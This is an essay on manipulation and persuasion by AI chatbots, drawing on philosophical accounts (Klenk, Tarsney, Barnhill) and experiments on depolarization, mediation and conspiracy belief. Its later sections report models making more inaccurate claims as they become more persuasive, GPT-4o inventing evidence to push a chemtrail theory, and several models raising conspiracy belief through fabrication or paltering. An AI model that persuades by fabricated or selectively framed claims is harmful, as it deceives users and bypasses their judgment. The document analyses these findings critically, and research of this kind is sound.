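A role partner gives people an impression of what members of a party think, so on the trickery view, whether it manipulates them depends largely on whether that impression is true. The two main experiments with role partners used similar chatbots but differed in whether the impression was true.

Suppose Ruth is a Democrat. She thinks it equally likely that 20% of Republicans share her opinion on aid and that 60% do, which makes her best estimate 40%. She then meets a Republican picked at random, who agrees with her. This is three times as likely to happen if the true share is 60% as it is if the share is 20%. She should now think the higher figure three times as likely as the lower one, and her best estimate rises to 50%:

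0.75 × 60% + 0.25 × 20% = 50%.

If he had disagreed with her, the same reasoning would have lowered her estimate to about 33%. In both cases she learns something, because what a randomly chosen Republican says depends on what Republicans think.

*Challenging Partisan Expectations Reduces Political Polarization* assigned the chatbot's stance at random, so a Republican chatbot was just as likely to agree with Ruth if 20% of Republicans shared her view as if 60% did. Her estimate should therefore have stayed at 40%. If she treated the chatbot as a typical Republican, she would have raised her estimate to 50% when it agreed with her or lowered it to 33% when it disagreed. So two people exactly like Ruth could have left the experiment with different beliefs about the same Republicans.

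A chatbot that claims to speak for "many Republicans" can mislead people even if the claim is literally true. A tenth of a large party is still many people, but most listeners will take "many" to mean a substantial part of the party. An advertisement that shows a vigorous cowboy smoking works in a similar way, because it suggests that smokers are healthy without saying so.

The researchers could answer that they were correcting the common mistake of underestimating how much one agrees with the other party. If Ruth makes that mistake, hearing from a Republican who agrees with her may bring her closer to the truth. This is a fair defence by the influencer's standard, because people who believe they are doing that aren't trying to trick her.

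However, a general tendency doesn't show that Ruth is wrong about this issue. Some participants had probably judged the other party correctly on the topic they chose, and for them the agreeing chatbot created a misperception. Participants seem to have been partly aware of this, because they rated the chatbots that defied expectations as less representative of their party. They still thought afterward that the parties were closer together.

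The only clear effect that lasted was that people saw a greater distance between themselves and their own party after meeting a dissenting member of it. Nobody had checked whether that belief was true, either. If it was false, people were still misled after the drop in hostility had faded.

The researchers present the chatbot as a tool for studying how such conversations work, not as a way to depolarize the public. The experiment was meant to separate party from opinion, and a chatbot that always gave the typical party view couldn't have done that. But the researchers also suggest that AI systems could reduce polarization by strategically disrupting what partisans expect. If a company did this with its users without first finding out what party members think, the impressions it gave of those members would be accurate only by luck.

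Lira Luttges and colleagues considered designing chatbots to contradict stereotypes, but chose the simpler approach of asking the model to portray a typical party member. They reasoned that if people have an exaggerated view of the other party, an accurate portrayal will contradict it. They checked participants' estimates against real members' answers. Participants whose estimates improved more also tended to grow warmer toward the other party.

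Their chatbots were still wrong about the parties, so we need to ask whether a trick can produce a less mistaken belief. A Democrat might guess that Republicans average 2.5 on the environmental questions, when the true figure is 3.73, and then adopt the Republican chatbot's position of 3.08. Her error would shrink from 1.23 points to 0.65. By Noggle's norm for beliefs, the chatbot would have brought her closer to the ideal.

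Another Democrat might have started with a guess of 3.7, which is off by only 0.03. If he adopts the chatbot's position, his error grows to 0.65. The chatbot has misinformed him, although it did nothing different. By the influencer's standard, nobody tricked him, because the researchers tried to create an accurate portrait and failed. Lira Luttges and colleagues expect that chatbots calibrated to survey data would do better, and such a chatbot would help both people.

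This makes the difference between informing and tricking fairly precise. Both teams had a chatbot speak for a party, and both changed how people saw that party. But if Republicans changed their minds about the environment, a model meant to portray a typical Republican would have to change its answers to stay accurate, while the chatbot with an assigned stance could keep giving the same ones.

### Presenting the middle as the reasonable place

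Walter told Ruth's chatbot to make clear that it considered the moderate position best. The word "moderate" praises a position as well as describing it. It suggests that people further from the middle have got carried away, and that someone who moves toward the middle is becoming more sensible.

But the middle of a scale depends on where its ends are. Suppose one survey offers options for aid from nothing to $100 billion a year, and another offers options from nothing to $200 billion. The middle is $50 billion in the first and $100 billion in the second. A chatbot instructed to bring everyone to the middle would recommend twice as much aid in the second survey, even though the war and the budget were the same. If it led people to think the middle was reasonable because it was the middle, it would be presenting a bad reason as a good one.

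*Challenging Partisan Expectations Reduces Political Polarization* measures moderation as movement toward 50 on a 0-to-100 scale, on which participants rated how strongly they agreed with a one-sentence summary of their own opinion. If someone's agreement with "I believe women should have the same legal rights as men" fell from 95 to 60, she would count as more moderate, but few people would say she had become more reasonable. The researchers used the midpoint only to measure change and never recommended it to anyone.

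There are better arguments for the middle. On Walter's scale, the middle was the existing policy, and someone could sincerely think that the current level of aid was right. Splitting the difference can also be a fair way to settle a dispute when people must act together. And when many people independently estimate a quantity, their average is often closer to the truth than most of the individual guesses. That last argument doesn't apply to Walter's chatbot, though, because the midpoint of a scale is not an average of anybody's opinions.

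Whether the chatbot misled Ruth therefore depends on what she took its recommendation to mean. When an adviser tells us that an option is best, we usually assume that someone has compared it with the alternatives. Walter picked option 4 because it was in the middle. If Ruth gave the recommendation extra weight because she assumed somebody had assessed the case for aid, she relied on a false belief that the chatbot did nothing to correct. If she ignored the recommendation and considered only the arguments, this trick had no effect on her.

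### Wording that hides a disagreement

People can also be wrong about whether they agree. One participant in the experiment by Crabtree and colleagues told the chatbot that everyone should be treated equally under existing laws. The chatbot called this a valid perspective, then asked whether he would support "consistent application of anti-discrimination laws across all states". It had just pointed out that protections vary from state to state, so it was asking about giving people the same protections everywhere, which would require new laws in some places. He might say yes and mean only that courts should apply whatever laws they have without favouritism, in which case he wouldn't have agreed to the same protections everywhere.

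In another conversation, a participant agreed that everyone should be treated equally and respectfully. The chatbot then brought up letting transgender people use bathrooms that match their gender identity, and after that, contacting lawmakers. It asked for her opinion at each step, which gave her a chance to object. But it also described the bathroom policy as a matter of fairness and respect for everyone, so opposing it would have seemed to contradict what she had just said. The chatbot didn't mention that many people who believe in equal treatment disagree about what it requires in bathrooms.

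The survey had a similar weakness. Two of the statements it used to measure support were that transgender people "deserve the same rights and protections as other Americans" and that Congress should pass laws against job discrimination. Someone who thinks the law already treats everyone alike can accept the first and reject the second, so agreement with the first doesn't show which policy a person wants.

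A mediator has a stronger incentive to use such wording because it is looking for a text that everyone will endorse. In the earlier example, three of the five people discussing the voting age want to lower it to 16. Suppose the machine drafts the statement "Young people deserve a real say in the decisions that affect their lives." The three supporters take this to mean votes at 16, while the two opponents take it to mean youth councils. If even one supporter prefers this draft to the statement that calls for a lower voting age, the draft can win in the same way as a compromise would. But a compromise, such as lowering the age for local elections only, gives each side part of what it wants, whereas the vague statement leaves them still disagreeing but believing that they agree.

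The round of critiques may not reveal that members interpret the statement differently, since a member who is happy with her own reading sees nothing to criticise. A mediator could check by asking each member what follows from the text, for example whether a 16-year-old should be able to vote in the next general election. Opposite answers from people who endorsed the same statement would show that they agreed only on its wording.

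Some evidence suggests that the Habermas Machine did better than this. Outside raters found its statements clearer than those of the human mediators, which would be surprising if it had relied on vagueness. Agreement also rose on short positions such as "Taxes are too high", whose wording the machine couldn't have adjusted to suit the group. We can't tell from either result whether group members understood the winning statement the same way.

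Diplomats sometimes word a treaty loosely so that both governments can sign it. This tricks neither government, because both know that they have left a question open. But if the members of a group endorse a vague statement and think they have settled something, they have a false belief about one another, so they have been tricked by the objective standard. Nobody tricked them by the influencer's standard, because the team trained the machine to find statements that people would endorse, not to hide their differences. If the session's organiser notices that members understand the statement differently but still sends it to a minister as the group's agreed position, the organiser is misleading the minister by either standard.

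## The views that manipulation is pressure or indifference to reasons

A group member may understand a statement and still endorse it only because everyone else has. Nobody has tricked him, and if he has a complaint, it is that refusing had become uncomfortable.

### Pressure short of coercion

Ruth Faden, Tom Beauchamp and Nancy King gave one of the earliest philosophical accounts of this kind of influence in 1986. In their example, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy quotes, a physician makes it clear he will be upset if a patient doesn't take a drug. The patient isn't convinced he should take it and could refuse, but he agrees because refusing would be awkward and he wants a good relationship with his doctor. The physician has neither persuaded nor coerced him, and Faden, Beauchamp and King classify such in-between cases as manipulation.

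Michael Kligman and Charles Culver focus on the influencer's purpose. A physician, for example, starts to manipulate a patient when he stops trying to convince the patient in good faith and tries to get the patient's agreement by pressing on whatever he thinks will work. Joel Rudinow's definition is narrower, counting pressure as manipulation only if the influencer aims it at a supposed weakness that will leave the other person unable to resist. Most philosophers who discuss pressure treat it as one form of manipulation among several, so a system that puts no pressure on anyone may still manipulate in another way.

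Marcia Baron describes manipulativeness as the vice of going too far in trying to influence other people. The opposite vice is failing to step in at all, as when a host lets a drunk guest drive home. Her account covers both pressure and trickery, but also things that aren't manipulation. The encyclopedia gives the example of someone who keeps offering good arguments to a person who has every right to decide for herself and has said she doesn't want to hear them. Walter came close to this when he told his chatbot to end the conversation only once the participant was convinced. But Ruth's conversation lasted six minutes and she risked nothing by disagreeing, so there was little pressure on her.

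### One dissenter in a group of five

An AI mediator can put more pressure on people than Ruth's chatbot did, because it can tell them what the rest of their group thinks. Suppose Carl and four others are using a mediator to discuss whether to lower the voting age to 16. The other four endorse a statement in favor of lowering it for local elections, and Carl doesn't. The mediator could show him the statement and ask for his criticisms. It could add that the other four have endorsed it. Or it could tell him that the session will end only when all five agree, so he is keeping the others waiting.

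Asking Carl for criticisms puts no pressure on him, but telling him that he is holding everyone up clearly does. Reporting the four endorsements is harder to classify, because it both informs him and makes refusing less comfortable.

Carl may need the information. If the five have to settle on something together, he should know what the others will accept. Their agreement can also be evidence. Suppose the question is whether lowering the voting age would raise turnout, and each of the other four has a 60% chance of being right. If Carl has no view of his own and all four reach the same answer independently, the odds that they are right are

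(0.6 / 0.4)⁴ ≈ 5 to 1.

But a mediator drafts many statements and searches for one that the participants will endorse, so four endorsements of the winning draft give Carl much less evidence than four separate answers would. If he hears only that everyone else agrees, he may give their agreement too much weight.

Kligman and Culver would ask why the organiser gave Carl the number. An organiser who wanted to inform him would report it even when only one other person had endorsed a statement, so one who reports it only when it is high is using it to get agreement. Rudinow's condition would apply if the model noticed from Carl's writing that he hates being the odd one out, and then reminded him that he was.

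Tessler's experiments provide some indirect evidence on whether people give way to the group. The drift toward the majority is what we would expect from conformity. But agreement didn't rise among people who only read and rated each other's opinions, although they could presumably see which side was larger, so knowing that one is outnumbered doesn't seem to be enough to raise agreement. A group statement might affect people in a way that separate opinions don't, since it presents the group as having reached a view. Members also wrote in private, which made refusing easy.

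Researchers could test for conformity directly by showing everyone the same statement and telling a random half how many others had endorsed it, then asking for each person's view both in front of the group and in private. Someone who changes their answer only in front of the group has probably yielded to pressure, while someone who also changes it in private may have taken the others' agreement as evidence, rightly or wrongly.

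False reports of agreement add trickery to the pressure. In *The Philosophy of Online Manipulation* (2022), edited by Jongepier and Klenk, Anne Barnhill describes how fake accounts can make a candidate look more popular than he is, which can then win him real supporters. A mediator could do the same by presenting its predictions of members' votes as votes already cast.

### Can a machine manipulate without intending to?

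Kligman, Culver and Baron all judge manipulation by what a person is trying to do. But a machine might pressure Carl without anyone having decided that it should. Suppose a company has its mediator test messages on thousands of groups and keep those that produce the most endorsements. The mediator might end up keeping "Only one of you still disagrees", even though no employee chose it or meant to make dissenters feel alone.

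One answer is that nobody has manipulated Carl, because manipulation requires an intention and the machine has none. *Can Machines Manipulate Us?*, a Cardiff University blog post by philosophers who favour dropping this requirement, describes a case that supports keeping it. Another person's influence suddenly fills a man called Daniel with a desire to get drunk and relive the early excitement of a past relationship. The influence bypasses his rational decision-making, but the other person hasn't manipulated him. It is hard to explain why this isn't manipulation if manipulation requires no intention.

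The other answer is that manipulation needs a purpose, but nobody needs to have that purpose in mind. *Rethinking Manipulation* (Klenk 2024) argues that an influence can have a function even if nobody intended its effect. A subscription page that makes it hard to cancel has the function of keeping customers, which is why the page looks as it does. This view also explains Daniel's case. His desire was a side effect of what the other person did, whereas the mediator kept its sentence because the sentence got people to agree.

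The second answer is better for AI, because otherwise a company could avoid the charge of manipulation by letting software choose its messages. It also separates the Habermas Machine from models trained to change opinions. Tessler's team trained the Habermas Machine to win endorsement, so the changes in people's views were a side effect. If developers train a model to change opinions, that is its function, whether or not they know how it does so.

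### Influence that would be the same without the reasons

Klenk builds his own account of manipulation on this idea of purpose. Klenk (2021), in *(Online) manipulation*, proposes that an influencer acts manipulatively if and only if two conditions hold:

1. The influencer aims to get someone to do, think or feel something by a certain method.
2. The influencer disregards whether that method shows the person any reasons there may be for doing, thinking or feeling it.

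Klenk first called such influence "careless" and later "indifferent", because manipulators often plan carefully. They are indifferent to whether the other person comes to see a reason. A parent may have an excellent reason for wanting a small child to put on a coat, and still pick whichever method gets the coat on fastest. By Klenk's definition that is manipulative, though he thinks it is often permissible. The definition does not depend on whether the aim is good, and in *The Ethics of Generative AI* Klenk (2025) warns that even benign persuasion may use manipulative means.

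Good arguments don't rule out manipulation either. Klenk borrows an example from Moti Gorin, in which a politician gives voters rational arguments only because she thinks they are the most effective way to win. She would have used something else if it had worked better.

This account suits AI systems trained to maximise endorsement or opinion change, because a training objective specifies exactly what the system selects for. Suppose such a system is choosing its next message to Ruth, who is at 6 on the aid scale. It can send message A, that the United States has already provided about $175 billion, or message B, that thoughtful people like her usually settle on option 4. It predicts that either message will move her 0.4 of a point toward 4. Because it scores messages only by predicted movement, it has no basis for preferring the one that informs her. If its prediction for B rose to 0.41,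 it would choose B.

The developers could change this by adding a term to the score:

score = predicted movement + k × information.

Let information be 1 for message A and 0 for message B. Any positive k breaks the tie in favour of A. With k at 0.05, A scores 0.45, so it still wins if B is predicted to move her by 0.41. k is the amount of persuasion the developers would give up to inform her, so Klenk's indifference corresponds to a k of zero.

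Now suppose k is zero and the system breaks the tie in favour of A. Ruth reads the same accurate sentence that an honest adviser might have sent her, but the influence is still manipulative under Klenk's definition, because the system would have sent the sentence even if it had been uninformative. Ruth has a reason to mind, even if this verdict seems unfair, because she can't rely on the system to keep informing her once flattery works slightly better.

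In *Ethics of generative AI and manipulation*, Klenk suggests looking for indifference by comparing what a system said with what it would have said if its aim had been to reveal reasons. If the system broke the tie in favour of A, an auditor making this comparison would find nothing wrong. The auditor would need to examine many conversations, especially ones in which the informative message is not the most persuasive.

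The account gives a mixed result for Ruth's actual chatbot. The chatbot's arguments do give reasons for option 4, but its instruction to get participants to like it had nothing to do with reasons, since liking a chatbot is no reason to change one's mind about aid.

### Objections to Klenk's account

Klenk's second condition concerns only reasons for the conclusion the influencer wants. Someone who sincerely wanted Ruth to see every reason for option 4, but kept quiet about every reason against it, would not count as indifferent. Yet one of the most objectionable things about her chatbot was that it withheld the other side. Klenk accepts that the idea of revealing reasons needs more work. The obvious amendment is to require concern for the reasons on both sides, but this would need the same exception for open advocates that Gorin's test needs.

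The account also seems to make manipulation far too common. It could cover most selling, because a seller usually doesn't aim to reveal the buyer's reasons. Klenk replies that manipulation need not be wrong, so finding a lot of it is no objection to the account. But this reply makes the word less useful to Ruth. If her chatbot manipulated her only in the sense that an ordinary shop assistant does, she still has to show what was wrong with that.

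Generative AI raises the same worry in a stronger form. In 2021 Klenk suggested that machines might be unable to influence people without manipulating them, because most could not understand what it means for one thing to be a reason for another. In *Ethics of generative AI and manipulation* he acknowledges that his view risks counting all generative AI systems as manipulative, which would blur the line between legitimate and illegitimate uses. His appeal to function offers a way to avoid this. If developers select a model by how well people can state the arguments on both sides after talking to it, revealing reasons is part of the model's function, whatever the model understands.

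The account has the advantage of keeping responsibility with the influencer. If manipulation has to be hidden, influence stops being manipulative once people learn to spot it, and Klenk worries that governments will prefer teaching people to do so over regulating the companies responsible. On his view, a warning may protect Ruth from an indifferent chatbot, but the chatbot's conduct is as manipulative as before.

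### What people would endorse on reflection

Tarsney (2024), in *Deception and Manipulation in Generative AI*, judges an influence only by its effects, which avoids questions about intention and function. He counts a statement as manipulative if it tends to move people's choices further from those they would endorse under "semi-ideal" conditions, and as deceptive if it does the same to their beliefs. So a message that changed Ruth's opinion about aid for the worse by this standard would be deceptive, and one that changed her vote for the worse would be manipulative.

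A person is in semi-ideal conditions when someone has shown her all the publicly available information relevant to a question and given her enough time to think about it, given its difficulty. Tarsney assumes much less than philosophers who, as is often done, imagine a perfectly informed and rational adviser. The person has limited time and may misread what she sees, reason badly or miss unpublished facts. He keeps the conditions modest so that researchers can come close to creating them. He also doesn't want developers or regulators to decide which beliefs are rational, because a system that tried to instill the "right" beliefs might hide a vaccine's side effects to convince people that vaccines are generally safe.

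To test a system, researchers would compare three things: what people think at the start, what they think after talking to the system, and what they endorse after reading a full briefing and taking time to reflect. Suppose a chatbot moves 100 people from 6 to 5 on the aid scale. After reflection, 70 of them would endorse 6 and 30 would endorse 4. The chatbot has moved the 70 one point further from their considered view and the 30 one point closer, so on average it has moved people

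(70 × 1 − 30 × 1) / 100 = 0.4

of a point further away. Tarsney would call it misleading, his word for both deception and manipulation. If the numbers were reversed, he wouldn't, even if the chatbot had said exactly the same things.

He concedes that researchers couldn't run this test at scale. Testing a single model would take thousands of hours of human work, and developers can cheaply produce many variants of a model. He suggests training separate AI systems to annotate other systems' statements with context readers need. Developers could reward an annotator when its notes bring readers closer to the views people reach after a long inquiry. They would have to collect those views only once per generation of models.

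The briefing also poses a problem, because nobody could read everything publicly available about aid to Ukraine. Somebody has to choose what Ruth sees, and that choice could affect what she endorses. Researchers could test this by giving different people briefings from editors with opposing views. If the readers' conclusions differed widely, there would be no single considered view against which to judge the chatbot.

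Tarsney's definition also counts accurate, well-meant statements as misleading if they lead people the wrong way. He accepts this because he thinks AI should meet stricter standards than people do. We tolerate a car maker that advertises its safety award without mentioning that a competitor won a more credible one, because we expect such omissions and the damage is limited. An AI could tailor half-truths like this to millions of people and be much better at finding ones that work.

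The more serious objection to Tarsney's definition is that it ignores how people reach a conclusion. Suppose Carl endorses the compromise on the voting age because he can't stand holding up the group, but he would also have endorsed it after a week of reading. By Tarsney's standard nobody has manipulated him, because he reached the same conclusion he would have reached on reflection. But he never got to reflect, and that is a loss for anyone who cares about his autonomy.

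### Asking what is objectionable instead

Both accounts leave out the most obvious difference between the two messages to Ruth, which is that A told her something about aid and B flattered her. Klenk looks at why the system chose a message, and it would choose either one purely for its effect. Tarsney looks at where Ruth ends up on aid, and both messages move her the same distance.

There may be no single feature that makes an influence manipulative. Cohen (2025), in *An Elusive Concept*, places manipulation in an area bounded by rational persuasion, deception and coercion. He calls it a cluster concept because its cases resemble a central example to different degrees. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, his central idea is that a manipulator operates a person like a mechanism. An influence fits this metaphor better the more it gets inside the person's head, exploits psychological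 weaknesses, lacks transparency, has effects the person doesn't want and departs from what people would expect in the situation.

Ruth's conversation lacked transparency and departed from what she had reason to expect, but the chatbot doesn't seem to have exploited any particular weakness. Whether the effect was unwanted depends on what she would say if she learned about the system prompt. For Cohen, the conversation lies somewhere between clear manipulation and clear persuasion, with no sharp boundary between them. Someone who cares most about transparency will place it nearer to manipulation than someone who cares most about exploited weaknesses, and we can't tell from Cohen's list which of them is right. Its place on the scale also wouldn't settle whether Ruth has a complaint, because Cohen thinks much manipulation is harmless.

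Barnhill concludes that people working on practical ethics shouldn't spend much time deciding what counts as manipulation. In her chapter in Jongepier and Klenk's volume, she discusses Barack Obama's 2012 campaign, which found out which issues undecided voters cared about most and sent them his positions on those issues. If all the messages were true, they would not count as psychological manipulation on Faden and Beauchamp's account, because they improved the voters' understanding. By Noggle's standard or Cass Sunstein's, whether they were manipulative depends on how much of a candidate's platform a voter ought to consider, which is a question about voters rather than about the meaning of "manipulation".

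She recommends finding out which feature of an influence led people to call it manipulative, and then asking whether that feature is a problem. The influence might have involved something hidden or misleading, skewed the information in one direction, called up an inappropriate emotion, or played on a weakness. She also warns that a strict definition can exclude cases that deserve attention. If manipulation had to be hidden, for example, the discussion would leave out an advertisement that openly stirred up racial fear. Sophie Gibert similarly argues that we can answer important moral questions about manipulation without defining it.

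This advice works better for judging a chatbot than for writing a law. The European Union's AI Act restricts manipulation, so regulators and companies need to know what counts as manipulation. Sunstein thinks an approximate definition is enough if it picks out the forms of manipulation that governments should regulate. Klenk wants a single definition because separate kinds of manipulation need separate remedies. For instance, a disclaimer might deal with hidden influence but would not help Carl, who knows exactly why he feels uncomfortable.

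Barnhill's questions give Ruth separate complaints about the one-sided arguments, the hidden plan and the instruction to make her like the chatbot. She can object to each whether or not together they amount to manipulation, and Walter could fix them one at a time.

Barnhill would also have us consider public opinion as a whole, not just individual conversations. Suppose a government offered the same chatbot to millions of people. Each of them might have only a minor complaint about six minutes of accurate but one-sided argument. But people's views on how much aid to give would cluster around the current level, and the government's system prompt would have helped produce the support for existing policy that politicians saw in the polls.

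## Whether people change their minds for good reasons

If a government's chatbot had shifted millions of people's views toward the current level of aid, the polls would not show why. A defender of the chatbot could say that people had learned something about aid, so the polls now reflected a better-informed public. A critic could say that the chatbot had made more claims than anyone could check, and that people had given in. We can't judge the chatbot by the reason view or the trickery view without knowing which explanation is closer to the truth.

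To change their minds for good reasons, people have to respond to what the chatbot tells them about the issue, and that information has to be true and reasonably complete. Renzo's Bianca reasoned well from false evidence, so she met only the first condition. Walter's evidence that learning and trust are associated with opinion change is too inconsistent to show whether either condition holds, but larger experiments have tested both.

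### What persuades people

In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) had 76,977 British adults talk to AI models instructed to persuade them on one of 707 political issues. Participants rated their agreement with a position on a 100-point scale before and after talking to the model for about nine minutes. The researchers compared them with people who had no persuasive conversation.

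Researchers prompted the model to use one of eight strategies, such as telling stories, appealing to the person's moral values, or giving plenty of facts and evidence. Facts worked best, moving opinion by 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 for a plain prompt to be as persuasive as possible. Moral appeals and deep canvassing, a technique that relies on long, sympathetic conversation, both did worse than the plain prompt. Giving the model information about the person it was talking to added less than half a point.

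The team also counted the checkable factual claims in the conversations. Each additional claim was associated with about 0.3 points more persuasion, and the number of claims explained 44% of the variation in persuasiveness between the experimental conditions. This supports the defender, since people seem to respond more to information than to stories or flattery.

But the information became less accurate as the models became more persuasive. Overall, 81% of the claims were accurate. When the researchers told a March 2025 version of GPT-4o to rely on facts, only 62% of its claims were accurate, compared with 78% under the other prompts. For the most persuasive combination of model, training and prompt, they estimated that a conversation would contain 22 claims, almost 30% of them inaccurate. Conversations in the average condition had fewer than six claims, 16% of them inaccurate.

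One of the training methods closely resembles the system Klenk condemns, which scores messages only by how far they will move someone. The researchers trained a second model to predict how much a reply would change the listener's mind. At each turn, the chatbot wrote at least a dozen replies and sent the one predicted to be most persuasive. In open-source models, this raised persuasion by 2.3 points, added about one claim per conversation, and lowered the share of accurate claims by 2.2 percentage points. The chatbot used more information because information persuaded people, and the scoring did not penalise inaccuracy.

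The false claims don't seem to have been what persuaded people. When Hackenburg and colleagues told one model to make up information, it made slightly more false claims but was no more persuasive. The errors look like a by-product of making so many claims. This is somewhat reassuring, but the false claims didn't make the models less persuasive either.

Facts also seem to matter in real campaigns. *Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues*, by Lin, Czarnek and colleagues (2025), describes four experiments on the American, Canadian and Polish elections of 2024 and 2025 and a Massachusetts ballot measure on psychedelic drugs. Three to five rounds of conversation with a chatbot changed people's preferences more than political advertisements usually do, and about a third of the effect remained more than a month later. The chatbots persuaded voters mainly by presenting relevant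 facts and evidence.

### More claims than a person can make

If AI persuades by supplying information, it should have an advantage over people who supply it more slowly. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) tested this in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* by comparing AI models with 56 elite debaters, including four world champions. The debaters chose the issues, did about eight hours of paid research and could win prizes of up to £1,000. The AI models moved opinion by about 13 points, the debaters by 8.3 and professional canvassers by 6.9. In a separate experiment, a chatbot increased donations to Save the Children by about three times as much as canvassers did, compared with a conversation that didn't ask for money.

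The debaters' replies averaged 54 words and took about a minute and a half to write, while the models produced 294 words almost instantly. When the models had to write replies of human length at human speed, the number of checkable claims in a conversation fell from about 37 to 12, and the models did no better than debaters who had practised against them.

These results fit the view that people respond to information, but across the 13 groups of human and AI persuaders, the total number of claims predicted persuasion better than the number of accurate ones. Listeners were also bad at noticing falsehoods. The share of a persuader's claims that were false barely correlated (0.05) with the listener's sense that the persuader had lied or made things up. The feeling of having learned a lot was as closely associated with false claims as with true ones. People's reports of learning, which Walter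 relied on, are therefore poor evidence that they learned anything true.

Hackenburg and colleagues offer three possible reasons the number of claims matters, but their data can't distinguish between them. Each claim might add a little to the case. A longer list might be more likely to include the one argument a particular listener cares about. Or people might take the length of the list as a sign that the case is strong.

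Someone moved in either of the first two ways is responding to reasons, if the claims are true. Judging a case by the length of the list is a shortcut, and it works much less well with AI. When a human debater produces a dozen facts in favour of more aid, Ruth can infer that he has done some work and that the facts were there to find. A model can produce 37 claims for either side in a few minutes, so she has no reason to infer anything from the number. Researchers could test for the shortcut by giving everyone the same number of true claims but making half of the claims irrelevant in some readers' lists. If those readers moved as far as the others, the length of the list would be what persuaded them.

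Opinions that people have thought through tend to last longer than those they pick up casually, so how long an effect lasts may indicate how carefully people thought. When the team surveyed participants again five to ten months later, the effect of talking to AI had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the effect of talking to a person had fallen from 7.3 to 0.4, too little to distinguish from zero. AI kept at least as large a share of its effect as people did, so there is no sign here that participants thought less carefully about what AI told them. Almost all of the change had gone, but that doesn't show that participants had changed their minds for bad reasons, since they may have forgotten good ones.

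### Taking the facts away

*Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI* (Costello, Pennycook and Rand, 2024) reports the study of 2,190 conspiracy believers mentioned earlier. GPT-4 Turbo responded to each person's own reasons for believing, and belief fell by about 20% and was still down two months later. Many psychologists had thought that such beliefs met emotional needs and that evidence would do little to change them. A more direct way to test whether facts change minds is to remove them from the conversation.

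The chatbot might instead have succeeded because it was polite, seemed neutral and wrote at length. In a follow-up, *Just the Facts*, Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2026) changed these features one at a time. Their first experiment included 1,290 Americans, who started out about 82% confident in a conspiracy theory they chose themselves. The table shows how far belief fell in the main conditions.

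| What the researchers changed | Average fall in belief, in points out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 10.9 |
| They told participants that the AI would try to change their minds | 9.1 |
| They presented the conversation as a debate | 11.9 |
| They told the AI to inform people rather than persuade them | 11.6 |
| They told the AI to be brief, which halved the length of its replies | 13.8 |
| They told the AI to persuade without evidence or reasoning | 3.8 |

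Only the last change clearly weakened the effect. Without facts, the model told more stories and talked more about how conspiracy theories harm people, but neither was a good substitute. The AI that only informed people did as well as the one that tried to persuade them, which is some evidence against the idea that these conversations depend on rhetorical tricks. But the experiment could reliably detect only differences of about six or seven points or more, so telling people about the AI's aim may have weakened the effect slightly.

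The brief version is also relevant to whether people are swayed by the number of claims. It made about a third fewer claims than the standard version and was no less effective. In the second experiment, with 903 participants, a single message that answered the person's own reasons reduced belief by 11.8 points, compared with 14.6 for a full conversation and 1.4 for a chat about something unrelated. Perhaps a few relevant facts are enough when someone has already explained why they believe something, whereas on a broad political issue the model has to try many arguments before one works.

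If people were weighing evidence, we would also expect those who are more willing to revise their beliefs to move further. When Costello and colleagues returned to data from the 2024 study, they found that people who scored higher on a measure of open-minded thinking had moved further, though they had answered those questions only after the conversation. People who trusted AI more also moved further, so some of them were probably taking the chatbot's word for it. But even people with little trust in AI moved about 11 points more than people who had talked about something else.

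The evidence on election denial is less clear. For *Dialogues on Democracy*, Hopkins, Costello and colleagues studied 1,802 Republicans who believed claims of fraud in the 2020 presidential election. In their second experiment, one chatbot argued against each participant's own fraud claim. Another told participants that the claim was false but was instructed not to use facts or reasoning. A third debated whether cats or dogs make better companions.

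Compared with people who had debated about pets, those who heard arguments against their own claim became 3.1 points less confident in it, while those who heard only that it was false didn't change. We would expect this if reasons were what persuaded people. But participants also rated how likely it was that fraud had changed the result of the election, and there the arguments lowered belief by 2.8 points, while simply being told the claim was false lowered it by 3.3.

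On the question of who really won, then, telling people they were wrong moved them about as far as showing them why. Some may have taken the AI's word for it or given the answer they thought was expected. In the first experiment, however, arguments moved people 2.5 points further on this question than a bare denial did. All these effects are small, and the two experiments together don't show whether evidence or mere assertion changed people's minds about the result.

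### Arguing people into conspiracies

People who weigh evidence well should be harder to convince of false things than of true ones. An early sign of this was that the original chatbot couldn't talk people out of believing in conspiracies that had really happened, such as the CIA's MK-Ultra project, according to the Los Angeles Times' *AI can rescue people from conspiracy theory rabbit holes* (2024). Either people recognised that the chatbot's arguments were bad, or it had no good ones and didn't invent any.

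Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026) studied this with 3,996 Americans in *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*. Each participant named a conspiracy theory they were unsure about. The researchers randomly assigned a chatbot to argue for or against it, and in most versions allowed the chatbot to lie. A fact-check classed 91% of the theories as false and 2% as true.

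One participant was 49% confident that the government spreads chemtrails to control people's behaviour. GPT-4o agreed and supplied invented evidence, and his confidence rose to 99%. After a second conversation corrected the false claims, his confidence fell to 10%.

On average, the standard version of GPT-4o raised belief by 11.9 points when it argued for a conspiracy theory and lowered it by 12.9 when it argued against one, a difference that could easily be due to chance. A version without safety training produced similar results. Participants thought the chatbots that promoted conspiracy theories made stronger arguments and gave them more new information than the chatbots that argued against the theories. They also rated the chatbots promoting the theories as no more biased.

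This makes the results of *Just the Facts* harder to interpret. Facts change minds, but so do statements that only sound factual, and people usually can't tell the difference during a conversation. Costello and colleagues conclude that this kind of persuasion is "truth-blind from the receiver's side". This also suggests that the original chatbot failed with MK-Ultra because of what the model would say, rather than because its audience was hard to fool.

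The truth has an advantage if the persuader has to use only accurate arguments. In another experiment, the researchers gave GPT-4o this instruction, and it still lowered belief in conspiracies by 11.0 points when it argued against them, but raised it by only 4.6 when it argued for them. In about 15% of the conversations where it was supposed to promote a theory, it didn't, and often argued against the theory once it began listing accurate facts. Even when it did promote the theory, it was less persuasive than the unrestricted model.

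But the restricted model still raised belief somewhat, mostly with accurate claims. It could pick out suspicious facts, leave out their context, or put two true statements side by side to imply something false. Researchers call this paltering. It resembles what Walter's chatbot did with the two lists of arguments, although Walter was promoting a reasonable policy, not a conspiracy theory.

The team also tested four more recent models on the same audience, instructing each to promote a conspiracy theory and allowing it to invent evidence. Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3 Pro and Grok 4 raised belief by 16 to 23 points. GPT-5.2 usually did not follow the instruction and argued against the theory instead, so belief fell by 14 points.

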